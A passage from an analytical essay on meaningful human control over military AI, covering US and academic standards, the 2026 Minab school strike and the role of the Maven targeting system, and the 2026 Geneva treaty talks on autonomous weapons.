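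The American standard of "appropriate" human "judgment" is easier to satisfy than "meaningful human control". A commander who thinks carefully and then releases a weapon that nobody can recall has exercised judgment, but she has no power over what happens next. "Appropriate" also sets no minimum, whereas "meaningful" at least implies that some kinds of human involvement aren't good enough. The commander may therefore meet the American standard even if she had too little information about where the weapon was going.

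American officials have defended this flexibility in the UN talks by arguing that no fixed level of judgement suits every situation. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree on this point and treat the 2012 directive as a good example of setting different rules for different weapons. It let weapons select targets on their own only if they used non-lethal, non-physical force against objects. Supervised weapons could defend bases and vehicles with people in them against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they didn't select human beings as targets.

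However, the same directive let senior officials authorise exceptions. A weapon that failed an American review one year could pass the next because the policy had changed, and no other government would have a say. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who may relax the rules, and less about whether the rules should vary.

### Principles for national defence

Mariarosaria Taddeo and three co-authors published five principles for AI in national defence in 2021. They differ a good deal from the five in Floridi et al. (2018), and matching the two lists is a matter of interpretation.

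| Principle of 2021 | Closest idea in the 2018 paper |
|---|---|
| Justified and overridable uses | Autonomy, which lets people delegate for good reasons and take the decision back |
| Just and transparent systems and processes | Justice, and the half of explicability that concerns how a system works |
| Human moral responsibility | The half of explicability that concerns who is responsible |
| Meaningful human control | None, though autonomy comes closest |
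| Reliable AI systems | Non-maleficence, in part |

The most important change is that meaningful human control becomes a principle in its own right. Anyone who wants a published principle that uses the phrase can cite the 2021 list. The addition suggests that Taddeo and her co-authors didn't think the older ideas of delegation and override were sufficient for defence.

Beneficence has no heading of its own on the new list. This makes sense because armed forces use some of these systems to harm their enemies, and it would be strange to ask whether a weapon promotes its target's well-being. The question under the new list is instead whether a use is justified. The laws and ethics of war therefore matter more, since they have to supply the justification.

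Human control can be named as one of five principles without being a prerequisite, so somebody may still weigh it against reliability and decide that a very reliable weapon needs less human control.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian officials have given death tolls ranging from more than 150 to more than 175. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including over 120 children. It found that guided weapons had also hit 12 structures in a neighbouring compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's military.

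Strong evidence indicates that the United States carried out the attack. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe it did (AsiaOne, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). President Trump said in June that nobody had done it on purpose and that mistakes happen, but he has also said that he didn't think it was an American missile (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported in November that the Pentagon still hadn't released the findings of its own investigation.

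Most accounts blame poor information. Futurism relays a New York Times report that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, and the military's computer systems didn't share information.

The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. The accounts may be compatible, since somebody could have received a tip about a commander and then looked up the building in an old database, but it is hard to tell without the Pentagon's findings.

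### What the Maven system did

Palantir's Maven Smart System is software that helps the US military identify targets. The Decoder reports that it included Anthropic's AI model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The military was therefore using AI to help choose targets on a very large scale when the school was hit.

It hasn't been established that Maven proposed the school as a target, or that an AI model made a mistake about it. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign said people were at fault. Albergotti adds that critics had been quick to suspect AI, partly because of a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting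 the target, but notes criticism of Maven itself. According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

None of these sources is conclusive. Palantir and Anthropic have an interest in the answer, and Albergotti's sources may have one too. The New York Times reported that the military was investigating whether AI or other data-processing software had contributed.

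The tracking condition applies to the whole system of people, data and software. If officers relied on a database that nobody had updated, the failure lies in how these parts worked together, so it is also misleading to ask whether people or AI had control.

### Why approval doesn't settle the matter

In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Cooper saying that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same statement, he said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days. Both claims may be true, but that speed makes it less reassuring that a human makes the final decision.

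A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a hypothetical 20 teams had shared the reviews equally and worked around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Planners may have studied many of the targets long before the war, and they may not have approved every suggestion. Only the military could supply the real figures, which would be better evidence of human control than a promise that somebody always decides. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who warns that reviewers may rely too much on the system, which would be automation bias under severe time pressure.

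More time might not have been enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrated tracking with a military system that has to register whether there are children at the target. Children were present at the target of the 28 February strike. The system, including the officers who approved the strike, failed the tracking condition whether it didn't register them or registered them and attacked anyway.

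A well-trained, sincere officer can still approve such a strike if all she sees is coordinates labelled as a military compound. Her approval then adds no new information. To catch the error, she needs a source independent of the database that produced the target, such as a recent image of the site or a list of schools. The UN mission considered the school clearly identifiable as civilian, so a fresh check would probably have revealed the mistake.

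If an officer approved the strike shortly beforehand, it may have satisfied a test of control that requires only a human decision close in time to the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule for preselected targets is better because it requires the person who approves the attack to confirm that nothing has changed that would make it unlawful. But the change at Minab apparently happened years before the war, so the officer would have had to check what had changed since the data were collected, not just since the attack was planned.

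An army could check for this by planting known errors, such as schools, in longer and longer lists of proposed targets.

It is less clear whether the strike met the tracing condition. The UN mission concluded that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly, which is worse than negligence. That conclusion is about a state, but tracing requires one suitable person. At Minab, the person with the knowledge may not have been the person with the responsibility. The analyst apparently knew about the site but may have had no part in the attack. Whoever approved the attack had the authority but may never have seen the note.

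The United States could pay compensation without resolving this. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that a state's liability can't replace the criminal responsibility of individuals, because compensation repairs harm but doesn't condemn the wrong, as a trial does. A trial would need evidence, but Lotz reports that the UN mission got no response when it asked for information and a meeting with American officials. In July, more than two dozen senators asked the Pentagon to publish its findings and a plan for preventing another such strike. Stewart and Ali quote an official who replied that the investigation was continuing.

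### The treaty talks in Geneva

A treaty on autonomous weapons might not have applied to the Minab attack, because the usual definition excludes attacks in which a person approves the target. Governments are still far from agreeing on such a treaty. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva, where a few opponents could block an agreement because it required consensus.

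According to Jurist, they told their group of experts to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the draft is finished. The main positions were as follows:

- The **United States** preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions.
- **Russia** raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. It also wanted to balance humanitarian concerns against the needs of defence.
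- **Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama** led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They argued that the laws of war weren't written for automated targeting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.
- The **Red Cross** wanted binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

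The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward, since the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots complained of delay. Both assessments are reasonable, because the experts now have a text to write and a deadline, but the governments that blocked a treaty mandate can also block a binding protocol in 2028.

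Supporters of a treaty could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating elsewhere, as supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines did. But the military powers whose weapons matter most would probably not join. The treaty would not bind those powers, though it could still put pressure on them.

Proposals also differ on what the rules should require. In 2021 the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design, and limiting the rest through measures that include human supervision and a power to veto. Amoroso and Tamburrini would go further by requiring a high level of human control for every weapon that governments haven't expressly exempted. Their approach would make it harder for a state to field a new kind of weapon before anyone had written a rule for it.

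The definition may matter as much as the rules. Like the American definition, the UN's covers only weapons that attack without human intervention, so software that proposes a thousand targets a day falls outside the rules as long as somebody approves each one, however quickly. Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, used broader terms at the UN Security Council three days after the conference ended. The title of her statement (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*) refers to any "weapon, technology or method of war" that would put the fighting beyond human control. An instrument with that scope could cover targeting software, and its drafters would have to specify what an officer must know, and how long she must have, before her approval counts.
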